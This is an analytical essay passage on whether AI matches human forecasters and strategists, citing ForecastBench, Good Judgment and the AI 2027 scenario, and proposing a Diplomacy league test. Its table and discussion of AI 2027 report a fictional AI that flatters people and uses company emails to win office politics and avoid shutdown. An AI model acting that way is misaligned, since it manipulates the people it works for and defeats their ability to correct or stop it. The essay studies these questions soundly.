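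Some forecasters dispute that AI has caught up with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. *The copier line*, a critique of those results, calculates that 442 of 527 entrants would have done better by copying the price, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore match superforecasters on such questions by staying close to the market price, which reflects what a crowd of people already believes.

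Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related objection. In one example, superforecasters barely changed their forecast about the US central bank despite dramatic news, and they were right, whereas an AI tied to market prices changes its forecast whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It admits that it has made few comparisons with AI itself. It also says that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in the quarterly contests, though it concedes that those contests use only short-term questions. By Wilson's figures, that margin had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

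Many of these questions have nothing to do with politics; a typical one is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is closer to the subject. The group, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, published experts' forecasts alongside those of three AI forecasting systems so that people can compare them as events unfold.

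Forecasting fits the feedback argument fairly well. A developer can take thousands of questions whose outcomes are already known, hide everything published after each question was asked, and score a model's forecasts in minutes. The outcomes took months to arrive, but a delay in feedback doesn't prevent fast progress if the same outcomes can be used to score new attempts.

Strategies differ from forecasts because the record covers only what the parties actually did. A strategist's rivals also respond to what the strategist does, while a forecaster only observes.

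### AI 2027's forecast for politics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly strong systems. It is one of the few forecasts to give dates for AI progress in both programming and politics.

| Date in the scenario | Programming and AI research | Politics and strategy |
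|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Like a below-average professional programmer | No comparable milestone |
| March 2027 | Better than the best human programmer | No comparable milestone |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute | Good advice on short-term decisions, but too much flattery on those that are hard to evaluate |
| August to September 2027 | Better than any human AI researcher | Possibly too weak at office politics to avoid a shutdown |
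| November 2027 | Vastly better than the best AI researcher | Better at office politics than any group of people |

The entry for mid-2025 and the doubt about office politics come from the team's replies in the comments on *AI 2027*. The rest comes from the scenario itself.

Political skill therefore trails programming by about eight months, partly for the reasons in the four-premise argument. The scenario calls coding "an easy domain for procedural feedback". *AI 2027* says judgement about what to research is harder to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data. The lag ends when the AI becomes intelligent enough to teach itself other fields quickly. It becomes skilled at office politics through general intelligence and access to the company's emails and messages, rather than through training on thousands of scored attempts.

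The scenario depends on gains transferring much more fully at very high levels of ability than they have in experiments so far. If they don't, the lag could be far longer than eight months. Although the chapter is titled "Superhuman Politicking", events would make sense, according to an appendix, even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because people already want to trust it and it gives excellent advice.

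The political dates are still in the future, so they can't be checked yet. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. At that pace, the eight-month lag would become about a year.

The measures it discusses cover programming, computing power, company revenue and valuation, and how much AI speeds up research, but not politics. The scenario's makers had numbers to check for programming, which is easy to score, but nothing comparable for political skill, which is not. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes one of them acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". That remark is about mass persuasion, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI could win an argument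 inside a company whose emails it has read.

### Strategy among people who know one another

None of these tests puts an AI among people who know one another, remember what it did last month and can respond to it over a year. Diplomacy involves betrayal, but in the experiments so far the AI has played only with anonymous strangers or other models. In negotiation contests, the AI bargains over prices with parties it has no history with. Forecasting tests cover real politics, but the AI only predicts events and doesn't take part in them.

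A weekly league of Diplomacy players who used their own names would be a start. The league could give one seat in each game to an AI and choose at random which generation of model played. If all seven players were equally good and every game had a single winner, each would win about 14% of games. With the error rates used in the earlier examples, detecting that a model wins 25% of the time would take roughly 96 games, which a large club could manage.

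Comparing two generations of models is much harder. To distinguish a model that wins 25% of its games from one that wins 33%, the league would need about 500 games with each, with six human players in every game. Both models would be obsolete by the time the league finished those 1,000 games.

People who had lost to an AI for a season would also learn its habits, warn one another and perhaps agree to attack it first. Any strategist who keeps winning eventually faces such resistance, but a model trained only against opponents who didn't know it would not have been trained to handle it.
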